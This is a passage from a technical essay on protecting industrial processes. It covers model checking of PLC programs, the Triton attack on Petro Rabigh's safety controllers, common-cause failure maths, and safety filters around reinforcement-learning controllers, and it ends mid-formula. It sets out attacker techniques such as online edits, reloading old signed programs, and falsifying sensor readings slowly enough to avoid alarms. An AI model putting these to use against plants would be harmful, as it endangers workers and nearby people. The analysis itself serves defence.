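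The safety property is G ¬(level_high ∧ inlet), which means the inlet is never open while the switch is on. A model checker that searches deep enough finds a violation in which the switch stays on and somebody keeps requesting more liquid. The counter reaches zero after 100 scans. In scan 101 the switch is still on, but it has not just turned on, so the counter does not restart and the inlet opens. On the real tank the valve needs 30 seconds to close, so this could happen the first time the level reached the switch. If the valve was fully open and the outlet shut, the level would pass 3.0 m about 22 seconds after the switch turned on.

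A 15-second test would have found the fault, but only if the engineer had thought to run it. Sallai, Darvas and Blanco, in *Testing Solutions for Siemens PLC Programs Based on PLCSIM Advanced* (2019), report that violations found by model checking usually depend on exact timing or a number of scans, so they are hard to reproduce with ordinary tests. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, they built a tool that can replay a counterexample scan by scan on a simulated PLC. Developers can then keep the counterexample as a permanent test.

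A search with a depth limit of fourteen scans would find nothing wrong with the changed line, because fourteen scans of this program cover only 1.4 seconds.

The search must also cover unexpected sensor values. Dong and colleagues describe a tank whose pump starts when a low-level sensor signals and stops when a high-level sensor does. If the low-level sensor wrongly signals while the tank is full, the program restarts the pump without checking the high-level sensor. A search limited to cases where the two sensors agree would miss this fault. Their tool found 17 faults of this kind in 22 compiled PLC programs. It does not handle the proprietary formats that Siemens and Rockwell use, which excludes a large share of real plants.

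### A critical-command procedure at ITER

CERN develops PLCverif, an open-source tool that translates PLC programs into a form that existing model checkers can read. An early version helped check part of the protection system of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications* (Fernández, Darvas and colleagues, 2017) describes that work, which was still in progress at the time.

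ITER's interlocks protect the reactor from failed components and incorrect operation. During commissioning or maintenance, operators sometimes have to override an interlock from the supervisory system, and a garbled or misdirected message could switch off the wrong protection. The designers therefore did not assume that the connection to the PLC was reliable. An override takes three exchanges. In each, the supervisory system sends the PLC's number, the step number and an identifier for that step of the override, and the PLC replies. The PLC applies the override only if all three messages are correct, in order and within a time limit. It discards messages meant for another PLC and aborts the procedure after any other mismatch. The operator must also compare the codes on the screen with written instructions.

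The program had about 1,500 lines and more than 150 variables. The developers expected one property to hold: a correct first message always receives the correct first reply. After automatic simplification and some manual changes, such as shrinking the integers, the model checker found a violation in 29 seconds.

The counterexamples came mostly from the property, which did not account for messages for other PLCs, communication faults, or times when the override procedure was disabled. After the team excluded these cases, one counterexample remained, and the ITER specialists were still investigating it when the paper appeared.

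A second set of checks used a more exact model of the program. In some counterexamples, an override succeeded even though messages had arrived out of order or overlapped with erroneous ones. In others, the PLC completed an operation that the supervisory system had asked it to abort. These faults would be serious if real, because a compromised supervisory computer could send such messages. Fernández and colleagues leave open whether the program, the requirements or the translation was at fault. They had found other discrepancies at earlier stages, which the developers corrected.

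The team also checked a statement they knew to be false, that nobody can ever override an interlock. The counterexample is a full sequence of steps for overriding one. Engineers can then rule out the normal sequence and search again for unintended ones.

ITER's experience suggests a problem for any device that blocks programs automatically, as TSV does. If the first version of a property is usually incomplete, the device will reject good programs until somebody corrects the property. A plant should therefore test its properties on the program it already runs, and resolve every counterexample, before using them to block updates.

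CERN has since applied PLCverif more widely. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) reports that the tool revealed bugs in the system that protects people around one of CERN's accelerators, and that engineers corrected them before commissioning. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the verification of a complete program that keeps people out of radiation areas at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another verified it.

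The GSI program used functions whose code Siemens hides. The verifiers ran these functions in a simulator and wrote replacements that behaved identically in every case they simulated. A hidden function might still behave differently in some other case, so the result is a little weaker than a proof about the installed program.

### State explosion and timers

Each variable multiplies the number of possible states. CERN checked a safety program for a magnet test bench with 240 on/off inputs, which have 2²⁴⁰, or about 10⁷², combinations. Checking each property still took only one to two minutes on average, because model checkers handle large groups of states together. Numbers are harder to check than on/off signals. A 16-bit timer value has 65,536 possibilities, and eight such values have 2¹²⁸ combinations.

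Engineers can respond by limiting the number of scans, but then the result says nothing about later ones. According to *ESBMC-PLC+*, PLCverif's main model checker has this limitation, and its alternative for unlimited proofs copes badly with large numbers. *ESBMC-PLC+* uses k-induction, a proof in two parts:

- The property holds in the first k scans.
- Whenever it has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next.

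Together these prove the property for every future scan. The original tank program needs only k = 1, because an active level switch sets the counter to 100, whatever its value, and the inlet shuts in the same scan. The changed program has no such proof, because the inlet opens in scan 101.

*ESBMC-PLC+* compares its tool with PLCverif's alternative on four programs, each in a safe and an unsafe version. The tool was 400 to 2,000 times faster on programs with numerical timers, and it completed proofs that PLCverif's had not finished after 120 seconds. This is modest evidence, since it comes from eight runs by the tool's own developers. The tool also can't handle fractional numbers in ladder diagrams, the circuit-like drawings in which engineers write many PLC programs, so it could not check one that stores the tank's level in metres.

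TSV avoids counting time by letting a timer expire at any moment. This finds some faults quickly, because the search doesn't have to step through 100 scans for a ten-second wait, but it can also cause false alarms. If the original tank program used a built-in timer that restarts while the switch is on, TSV would include the impossible case in which the timer has expired and the switch is still on, and would reject a correct program. TSV also could not check the patent's three-second rule, because in its model even a two-second timer may never expire.

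A checker that counts scans can test whether a program obeys such a rule. An extension of PLCverif lets engineers state in structured English that a valve has not been open for more than a given number of scans. The count corresponds to a fixed number of seconds only if the scan time is steady. Thirty scans last 3 seconds at 100 ms each but 3.6 seconds at 120 ms each, so the engineer should calculate the limit from the slowest scan.

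### Changes made while the plant runs

Engineers can replace part of a PLC's program while the PLC keeps controlling the process. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes this method, called an online edit. Attackers may prefer it because it does not stop the process and operators are less likely to notice. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends an alarm whenever a PLC leaves its normal running mode, but an online edit may not trigger it.

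An online edit can also invalidate a proof. TSV starts its analysis with every variable at zero, as after a fresh start, but an edited program keeps the old program's values.

Suppose a new version of the tank program sets a "tripped" flag when the level switch turns on, clears it when the switch turns off, and keeps the inlet shut while the flag is set. This works from a fresh start because the flag always matches the switch. But if an engineer loads the new version while the level is already high, the old program has already recorded that the switch is on, so the new one detects no change and never sets the flag. The inlet then opens above 2.81 m, even though the model checker's proof contains no error.

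The verifier can prevent this by starting its analysis from every combination of values that the old program could leave behind, but that makes the search larger. It is simpler to allow the edit only when the level is low and the inlet is shut, or to have the new program set all its variables in its first scan.

### Going back to an old version

If the engineers discover the fault in the tank program and install a corrected version, the faulty version still has a valid signature, and its hash still matches an approved one. An intruder, or an operator with an out-of-date backup, can load the faulty version again, and it will pass both checks.

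The file check therefore has to compare the program with the currently approved version. The PLC can reject any version number lower than the current one, or a computer other than the engineering workstation can store the current hash. Kydles and Walter allow for the second option, with a safety server that manages the check values for all of a plant's safety programs.

A complete ban on old versions would itself be dangerous, because returning to the previous program is often the quickest fix when a new one malfunctions. But an old program may no longer suit the plant. If engineers have since fitted an inlet valve with twice the flow, the valve has to start closing at about 2.65 m, and a program that starts closing it at 2.81 m will let the tank pass its limit. A plant should therefore repeat the behaviour check on the old version, using the plant's current properties, before that version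 is needed.

### What manufacturers' protections cover

ABB says it tests its AC500 controllers with malformed data and heavy network traffic and regularly scans them for known vulnerabilities. It also advises owners to install the latest firmware and software. These measures make a controller harder to crash or break into, but they do not check what a program from an authorised workstation would do to the industrial process.

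The US agencies' August 2026 advisory recommends write protection, which blocks most unplanned changes to the controller's program. But someone has to turn it off for every legitimate update, and a compromised workstation can then send a different version of the program.

TSV alone cannot stop a program that bypasses its network connection. A plant could close this gap by giving the signing key to the verifier, which would sign a program only after it passes the behaviour check. The PLC would refuse any program without that signature, whether it arrived over the network or from a USB stick. This requires a PLC that verifies signatures in its own loading routine. The signature should cover the compiled program, because that is what the PLC runs.

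## What makes a validator independent, and how can it still fail?

A validator can run on its own computer and still share a network, a sensor or a password with the controller it checks. In 2017, intruders at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, used a shared workstation to load malware into the plant's safety controllers. Those controllers were meant to shut the process down if its ordinary controls failed.

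### Triton

The plant's safety instrumented system (SIS) consisted of Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. Dragos, an industrial security company, explains in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that each controller has three processors that run the same logic and vote on the outputs in every cycle. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service.

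In 2021, US prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence research institute, over the attack. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware, now usually called Triton, was meant to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to run normally. The indictment is only an allegation, but the technical analyses are consistent with much of this account.

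Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, found that the buffer zone meant to separate the plant's office and control networks was badly configured. The intruders crossed it and reached an engineering workstation in the ordinary control system. This workstation was also connected to the safety controllers, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Some of those controllers protected burners and sulphur-recovery equipment, where a malfunction could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas.

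The remaining barrier was a physical key switch on each controller, which someone must turn to "program" before the controller accepts new code. Some of the plant's controllers were already set to "program" while the process was running. Dragos believes that arbitrary changes to the logic would not have been possible with the key set to "run".

In June 2017, the intruders installed an early version of the malware on one controller, and the plant shut down within minutes. In August, an updated version spread from one controller to others within hours and caused another shutdown. E&E News reports that this shutdown happened at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August (Dark Reading gives 7 August) and that the operators noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. Gutmanis counted six infected controllers.

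The plant did not find the malware in June, and Gutmanis blames Schneider for treating the shutdown as a mechanical failure. Schneider replied that the plant, which did not suspect an attack, had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory. The loss of power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could test only whether they performed their safety function. They passed, and Schneider returned them. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant, but the company says it was not on site to review the controllers. A controller can pass a test of its safety function even if an intruder has been able to reprogram it.

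According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware, and the plant then went to a safe state. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) adds that the shutdown began when a validation of the controller's code failed. In Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, experts from Schneider and the consultancy ARC conclude that human errors enabled the attack and that the controller shut the plant down as designed. Gutmanis says the plant got lucky. These views are compatible, because stopping on an internal fault was correct, but a version of the malware without the bugs might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

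The plant was down for more than a week. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) describes two flaws in how the controller's firmware protected its memory, which Schneider and a US government team found during the investigation. Dragos had written in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. Schneider released a corrected version in June 2018 and offered to check other customers' controllers for the malware. It also repeated its advice to isolate safety networks, lock controllers in cabinets and show operators an alarm whenever a key is in the "program" position. In 2022, the FBI warned that older versions of the controller were still in use and open to a similar attack.

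### Eight things a validator can share

Petro Rabigh's safety controllers had their own processors, but they shared a workstation with the control system. Asking what a validator shares is therefore more useful than asking whether it is independent. The table lists eight things a validator might share, each with a failure that sharing permits and a test for it. Most of the tests should be run during a planned outage.

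| What the validator shares with the controller | A failure that this permits | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A burnt-out circuit board stops both | Remove the controller's processor and see whether the validator can still close the valve |
| Power | One blown fuse switches both off | Switch off each power supply in turn |
| Network | An intruder who reaches the controller can also reach the validator | Try to contact the validator from every computer on the control network |
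| Sensors | A false reading causes a harmful command and also makes it look safe | Change the controller's reading and see whether the validator's reading changes too |
| Actuators | A valve jams open, and neither can stop the flow | Hold the valve open and see whether anything else stops the flow |
| Software | One bug or exploit disables both | List the firmware, code libraries and programming tools of each and look for overlaps |
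| Design team | Both contain the same mistaken assumption | Ask an outside engineer to work out the limits again from measurements |
| Authority to change the rules | One stolen account can change the program and the rule that would have blocked it | Try to change a rule from every account that can change the program |

A shared design team is easy to overlook because its mistakes leave no visible connection between the devices. Suppose one engineer writes both the tank's control program and the validator's rules, and takes the inlet valve's closing time from an old data sheet. The sheet gives 20 seconds, but the valve now needs 30. The engineer therefore allows for the level to rise 10 cm while the valve closes, when it will actually rise 15 cm. The controller and the validator both start closing the valve 5 cm too late, and no test that compares the two will reveal the mistake.

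If an electrical disturbance changes a value in one of a Triconex controller's three processors, the other two outvote it. Voting does not protect against harmful logic loaded into all three, because they then produce the same harmful output. Using different processors or different programs in each channel makes such agreement less likely. *A safe programmable electronic system* (Halang and Śnieżek, 2010) describes a controller with two channels that can use different types of processor. But different programs can still share a mistake if their programmers worked from the same faulty specification.

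At Petro Rabigh, the weak points were the network and the authority to change rules. The key switch was supposed to ensure that only someone standing at the controller could change them. With the key in the "program" position, anyone who could reach the controller over the network could change them too.

### How much does one shared cause matter?

A channel is a complete path from a sensor, through some logic, to an actuator. Suppose a channel for closing the tank's inlet valve develops dangerous faults that nobody notices at the rate λ = 10⁻⁶ an hour, and engineers test and repair it once a year, so that T = 8,760 hours. At time t after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is about λt. Averaged over the year, this gives

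λT / 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

If the level rises dangerously at some random moment, there is about one chance in 230 that the channel will not respond.

Now add another channel that can also stop the flow by itself. If the two share no cause of failure, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and the average over the year is

(λT)² / 3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

This is somewhat more than the square of the single-channel result because both channels are most likely to be out of order late in the year, just before the test.

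Reliability engineers write β for the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other one. With β = 5%, the average becomes

βλT / 2 + ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

The shared causes account for only one failure in twenty but about 90% of the remaining risk. The extra channel makes the protection 18 times more reliable, but without the shared causes it would be 171 times more reliable.

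A third channel of the same kind would hardly help. If the same 5% of failures disabled all three, the result would still be about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing β to 2%, perhaps with a separate power supply and a different type of sensor, gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Testing every three months instead of every year gives about 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, because a shared fault can't stay hidden as long. Engineers usually have to estimate β, because a plant rarely has enough shared failures to measure it, so the comparison between these results is more reliable than their exact values.

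### An attacker has no failure rate

These formulas describe faults that arise by chance. If six controllers each had the failure rate above and failed independently, the probability of all six failing in the same year would be about one in two trillion. Triton infected six controllers in one plant because they accepted the same code and the intruders could reach them all. For that kind of attack, β is close to 100%, whatever its value for hardware faults such as burnt-out circuit boards.

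Chance failures also occur independently of dangerous events. If the tank's level rises dangerously once in ten years, and the two channels fail to respond with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, multiplying the two figures gives an overflow about once in 41,000 years. An attacker can make the two events coincide by disabling both channels and then opening the valve. Suppose such an attack succeeds with a probability of one in a thousand each year. This figure is invented, and nobody could measure it for a particular plant, but at that rate attacks would be about 40 times more likely than chance failures to cause an overflow.

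An intruder who has overcome one barrier probably has the skill and patience to try the next, so multiplying a separate probability for each barrier is unreliable. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told Dark Reading that the attackers had been in the company's network since 2014. Unlike random faults, they also learned from failure. The FBI said they got back into a file server after the August shutdown to collect information on how the plant had responded.

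Barriers that require different kinds of access are more useful than more copies of one barrier. An intruder on the network cannot turn a physical key or alter an overflow pipe. Dragos similarly says that to cause damage, an attacker has to find a place in the process where removing the safety logic leads to harm and no physical protection prevents it. It considers a plant shutdown much easier to cause. An overflow pipe at 2.95 m that can carry the full inflow of 0.02 cubic metres a second would keep the tank from overflowing even if the intruder controlled every computer in the plant.

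### When the readings are false

A validator with its own hardware, power and network will still approve a disastrous command if its readings make the command look safe. Its sensors are hard to separate from the controller's because both must measure the same equipment, such as a tank, and there is often only one good place to measure it.

The validator should at least not get its readings from the controller it checks, because that controller could send it recorded readings like those Stuxnet showed the operators. In the design by Lanotte and colleagues, the enforcer connects directly to the sensors. This also helps the operators, because the measurements sent to the supervisory network bypass the infected controller too.

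A direct connection does not help if the sensor is wrong. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and calculate the level from the liquid's density. If the plant switches to a liquid that is 10% lighter and nobody updates the sensor's density setting, it reads 2.70 m when the level is 3.0 m. The validator should start closing the valve at 2.81 m, but the true level is 3.12 m by the time the sensor reads 2.81 m. A second pressure sensor with the same density setting would give the same wrong reading. A change in density would affect a float switch near the top far less, because the switch responds to the liquid's surface.

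With two sensors, the validator can use the higher reading, which is the cautious choice for preventing an overflow. An intruder then has to falsify both sensors to hide a rising level, but one falsified or faulty sensor is enough to shut the inlet. With three, the validator can use the middle reading, so one bad sensor can neither hide an overflow nor cause a false trip, but an intruder who controls two sensors can still do either.

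#### Checking the readings against physics

A validator can also test whether the readings are consistent with each other. For the tank, it can calculate the change in level from the flow meters and compare it with the change shown by the level sensor. Suppose it does this over each minute and raises an alarm when the difference reaches 5 cm. If somebody replays a steady level of 2.5 m while the inlet is fully open and the outlet shut, the alarm comes after five seconds, when the true level is 2.55 m.

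A patient intruder can stay below the threshold. If the true level rises by 4 cm a minute while the reading remains at 2.5 m, the tank reaches 3.0 m in twelve and a half minutes without triggering an alarm. The engineer can add up the differences over a longer period, but errors in the flow meters add up as well. An error of 1% of full flow amounts to 0.1 mm a second, or 36 cm in an hour. A check over an hour would have to tolerate nearly that much to avoid false alarms during normal operation.

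The check also fails if the intruder falsifies the flow meter and level sensor readings together so that they satisfy the validator's equation, which is very simple for a tank. More measurements make this harder, particularly if they reach the validator by different routes. For example, the pump's electricity consumption depends on how much liquid it moves, and an intruder may forget to falsify it.

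The validator can make a recording easier to detect by disturbing the process slightly. If it opens the inlet by an extra 10% for 30 seconds, the level should end up 3 cm higher than it otherwise would, and a recording made earlier will not show this. An intruder who can simulate the tank will still pass the test, because the simulation can include the extra liquid. The disturbance has to be harmless, so the validator should not try it when the tank is nearly full.

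The validator cannot identify the false reading from an inconsistency alone. This hardly matters for the tank's inlet valve, because closing it prevents an overflow whatever the true level is. But for a reactor that needs cooling and must not freeze, no command is safe at every possible temperature, so the validator needs another trustworthy measurement before it can act.

### One platform or two?

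Engineers disagree about how closely to tie the safety system to the ordinary control system. Part of the case for combining them is lower cost. Dragos explains that the two can then share network wiring and technical support, and that operators can see the safety system's readings on their normal screens. The controllers can also exchange sensor data, so the plant can compare readings and find a faulty sensor sooner. However, an intruder on the control network can then attack the safety system directly.

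The reliability formula allows a rough comparison for chance failures. The earlier calculation used two channels, one in the control system and one in the safety system. If putting both on one platform improved the diagnostics enough to halve the rate of unnoticed failures, but doubled the shared proportion from 5% to 10%, the average failure probability would fall slightly, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the shared proportion tripled to 15% with the same diagnostics, the probability would rise to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. Supporters of integration can therefore be right about accidental faults, provided that the diagnostics improve that much and the sharing is limited.

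Manufacturers try to limit shared failures by separating the parts inside one product. Texas Instruments' *Functional Safety PLC Architecture Design* (2026) outlines a PLC with a fast processor for ordinary control and two safety processors, each with its own memory and connections, which check each other's results. Texas Instruments sells the chips for such designs. This arrangement protects well against a fault in one processor's memory, but less well against a flaw in the software that both safety processors run. Neither safety processor can detect a jammed valve without a measurement that reveals it.

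Better diagnostics do little to protect against attackers who can reach the control and safety systems by the same route. The intruders at Petro Rabigh needed only one workstation connected to both systems, so it made no difference that the safety controllers were separate devices.

A read-only firewall lets data leave the safety network but blocks commands and program changes from outside. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for applications that need data from the safety system, and CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) recommends one-way links wherever possible. Operators can still see the safety readings on their screens, but an engineer has to walk to the safety system's own workstation to change its program. Dragos notes that such changes should be much rarer than changes to ordinary control. A completely separate network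 would be safer still, but the ordinary controllers would lose the safety sensors' data.

The read-only arrangement seems the best choice for most plants, in addition to any separation the safety standards require. It keeps most of the diagnostic benefit, though staff have to walk to the equipment to make changes. A firewall is software and may have flaws, so a hardware link that physically cannot carry signals inwards is preferable where the hazard is serious.

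### Who validates the validator?

A validator can contain flaws like any other computer. The Triton investigation uncovered two, and CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module* later reported more vulnerabilities in older Triconex products. Another device that checked the validator would also need checking. Lanotte and colleagues give the usual reply, that a validator can be small enough and change rarely enough for people to check it thoroughly once.

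Halang and Śnieżek apply this idea extensively. They argue that redundancy helps with hardware because it wears out at random, whereas every software error is a design error that is there from the start. Their controller is therefore designed to make the software as easy to inspect as possible. Engineers build programs by connecting ready-made blocks, such as timers and comparisons. Experts verify each block once. About 70 blocks are enough for process engineering, according to a German guideline cited in the paper. An emergency shutdown program needs only four: three logical operators and a timer.

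The processor that runs the engineers' program has only two instructions. One moves data, and the other ends a step and checks that it finished in time. An inspector can reconstruct the diagram of connected blocks from the code installed in the controller and compare that diagram with the specification, so nobody has to trust the tool that translated the diagram into code. Everything runs on two channels, and if their results differ, comparators stop the system and put the outputs in a safe state.

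The programs are in read-only memory, which the licensing authority installs and seals. The Triton malware added code to the firmware in a running controller's memory. A controller without writable program memory should give such malware nowhere to put its code.

The reply is convincing for a rule such as "close the inlet at 2.81 m", because a few people can understand the whole program and an intruder on the network can't replace it. It is much less convincing for a validator that relies on a large simulation. Infrequent changes also don't seem to be enough by themselves. A safety program normally changes seldom, but the Triconex controllers accepted new code over the network whenever the key was in the wrong position.

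Leaving a validator unchanged also preserves its flaws. According to Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* (2018), the affected equipment at the Saudi plant dated from 2007, ten years before the attack. Plant operators hesitate to update safety controllers because each update needs testing and may require an outage. If the validator is in sealed read-only memory, correcting an error means replacing a chip and repeating the verification. These difficulties matter less if the validator has few flaws to begin with, which is another argument for keeping it small.

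The plant around the validator also changes, so a sealed validator can become outdated just as an old control program can. If engineers fit a larger inlet valve, the validator will keep working as its inspectors certified, but the tank may overflow. Inspecting the program alone cannot reveal that its limits no longer match the plant. The plant therefore needs a procedure for reviewing the validator's limits whenever someone replaces a valve, a pump or a sensor. The review should include a physical test, such as filling the tank with water during an outage and measuring where the level stops.

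## What guards a learned controller that runs the process itself?

With some effort, an engineer can read an ordinary control program and find the level at which it closes a valve. This isn't possible with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each result. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to maximize the total reward. The finished controller, called a policy, turns measurements into commands. A small policy for the tank might be a neural network with three inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output. None of its 4,481 adjustable numbers would be the level at which the valve closes.

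The 3.0 m limit affects such a policy only through the reward. Suppose the reward deducts 1,000 points for an overflow and adds 2 points a day for keeping the tank fuller, which raises the daily overflow risk by 0.1 percentage points. The expected penalty is 1 point a day, less than the 2 points gained, so a well-trained policy will keep the tank fuller. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety, where the limits hold on average, from hard safety, where they hold at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety during and after training, but standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee it in either phase.

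A policy also produces a command in conditions that never occurred in training, and its numbers don't show whether that command is sensible. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese automation company that built two of the systems described below, claims only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* that these systems change continuously through wear, new components and new price models, and that such changes may require retraining. An engineer who edits a PLC program can compare the two versions to see which lines changed, but retraining may change nearly every number in a policy. The retrained policy may then behave differently even in situations that the plant change did not affect, so a plant should treat it as a new control program.

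### What can a test run prove?

Suppose a controller runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate were λ per hour, the chance of such a run would be e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n, so an engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below

3 / n

The previous section assumed a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour for one protection channel. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would require the controller to run for three million hours, or about 342 years, without a failure. Yokogawa's first field test lasted 840 hours, which by itself rules out only rates above one failure in 280 hours. The count also restarts after retraining, and it is weak evidence of future reliability if next year's conditions differ from those of the test.

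A simulator can run many years of operation in a day, but the result depends on how well the simulator matches the plant. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) write in *AI and Functional safety* that "Training and Testing is not enough". After installation, the input data may drift away from the training data, a sensor may drop out, an attacker may alter a reading, or somebody may update the software that supplies the measurements. Myklebust et al. recommend monitoring the model's inputs and outputs for as long as it runs, and verifying it again after any retraining.

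Tests still help keep bad policies out of a plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that deploys a trained policy, rejects it, or abstains and leaves the plant to a conventional controller. The procedure first looks for the conditions in which the policy begins to fail, such as a certain combination of sensor noise and delay, and runs most of its simulations near those conditions. A second model then estimates the policy's risk, and the procedure raises this estimate according to how much that model underestimated the risk of 500 other policies.

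Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated processes, a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, which is a public benchmark. They counted a policy as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of scenarios from a mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful ones. Of the policies that the procedure deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. However, the procedure abstained on 11.4% of policies.

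One unsafe policy in 23 is acceptable for screening but far too many for a safety function. The formal guarantee is even weaker. It allows up to a 10% chance that a policy is both unsafe and deployed, and it covers only the stated mix of conditions. The definition of failure is also lenient. It combines the share of time outside the limits, the severity of the worst cases and the recovery time. If the last two were zero, a policy could spend 40% of a scenario outside its limits and still pass.

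### Learned controllers in working plants

Several plants have let learned controllers run part of a process, and all of them kept conventional guards around the AI.

In 2016, Google began using a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and operators applied them. By 2018 the AI controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that neural networks in the cloud predicted every five minutes how possible actions would affect energy use. The system dropped actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had defined. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen actions against a separate set of limits. This last check is the most independent, because the confidence estimate comes from the AI itself and an intruder in the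 cloud system might have been able to switch off the first set of limits. Google also gave up some of the possible savings by restricting the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed.

At ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa trained a policy on a simulator of the plant, and engineers compared its proposals with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, operators then reviewed the AI's proposals for six months and entered the accepted ones by hand. The AI began moving the valves itself only after this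 review. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier."

The largest recent deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers now run the core of the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with an amine solvent. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that engineers introduced the controllers one subsection at a time and left the plant's interlocks intact.

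The fourth case is a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where a learned controller ran a heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store.

| Plant | What the AI could change | What could overrule it | How long it ran | Result, and who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (2018) | Cooling settings, every 5 minutes | Limits in the cloud and on site, on-site rules as a fallback, operators | Some months by the time of the report | About 30% less energy for cooling; Google |
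| JSR, now ENEOS Materials (since 2022) | Two valves on a distillation column | Rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks, operators | 35 days without a break, then routine use for over four years | About 40% less steam; the companies |
| Aramco, Fadhili (2025) | Acid gas removal | Existing interlocks and safety functions | No duration published with the announcement | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity; the companies, first results |
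| Darmstadt research factory (2026) | Operating state of four heating components, every 3 minutes | The PLC's own rules if a temperature left its limits | 3 days | Higher cost and poorer heat supply than the ordinary rules; the researchers |

Yokkaichi provides the best evidence that a learned controller can be durable. Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant and while the raw material varied. But the steam saving does not show how the AI would do against a better conventional controller, because Yokogawa (2023) compares the AI with the steam that the plant used when people adjusted the valves by hand. And by the formula above, four years without a dangerous failure rules out only failure rates above roughly one every 16 months.

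The three companies report savings, but not how often a limit or an interlock overruled the AI. Two interventions in four years would suggest a very different controller from two an hour.

Darmstadt's results are less favorable and more detailed. In 90 simulated days, the learned controller cost 18% less to run than the ordinary rules. On the real equipment it cost 3.6% more, and the water fell short of its target temperature by 3.5°C, compared with 1.1°C under the rules. The real runs lasted only three days and began from different states, so the exact gap is uncertain. The simulator had matched measured electricity use to within 6% and gas use to within 5%, which many engineers would have accepted as good. The controller also behaved oddly, repeatedly switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never using the second heat and power unit.

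The guard at Darmstadt was simple. The PLC restored its own rules when a buffer tank's temperature left its permitted range (45 to 85°C during production) and returned control to the AI once the temperature was back in range. The guard therefore acted only after the temperature had crossed the limit. This is probably acceptable in a slow hot-water network, but it isn't for a tank that overflows at its limit. The PLC also kept direct control of the pumps and valves throughout.

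Other plants keep a person between the model and the process. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators at the German company Evonik review a model's recommendations before they adjust anything. Daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after the company began displaying the recommendations to operators. Human review works for decisions that can wait a few minutes, but Yokogawa also offers its AI for control cycles as short as 10 milliseconds, where only an automatic check is fast enough.

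### A safety filter for the tank

A safety filter calculates the smallest change that makes a command acceptable, so the AI keeps as much control as the limit allows.

Let m be the margin between the tank's level and its limit:

m = 3.0 − level

Let q be the inflow, d the outflow, and suppose the AI sends a new command every 10 seconds. The tank's cross-section is 2 square metres, so the margin after the next step will be

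next m = m − (q − d) × 10 / 2

The filter requires that

next m ≥ (1 − γ) × m

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. The margin can then shrink by at most the fraction γ in each step. After k steps it is at least (1 − γ)^k times the original margin, which is never negative. A tank that starts below its limit therefore stays below it, whatever the AI requests. This is the requirement from the discussion of untrusted supervisors, and the proof makes no use of how the AI works, so it survives retraining.

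Combining the two formulas gives a cap on the inflow:

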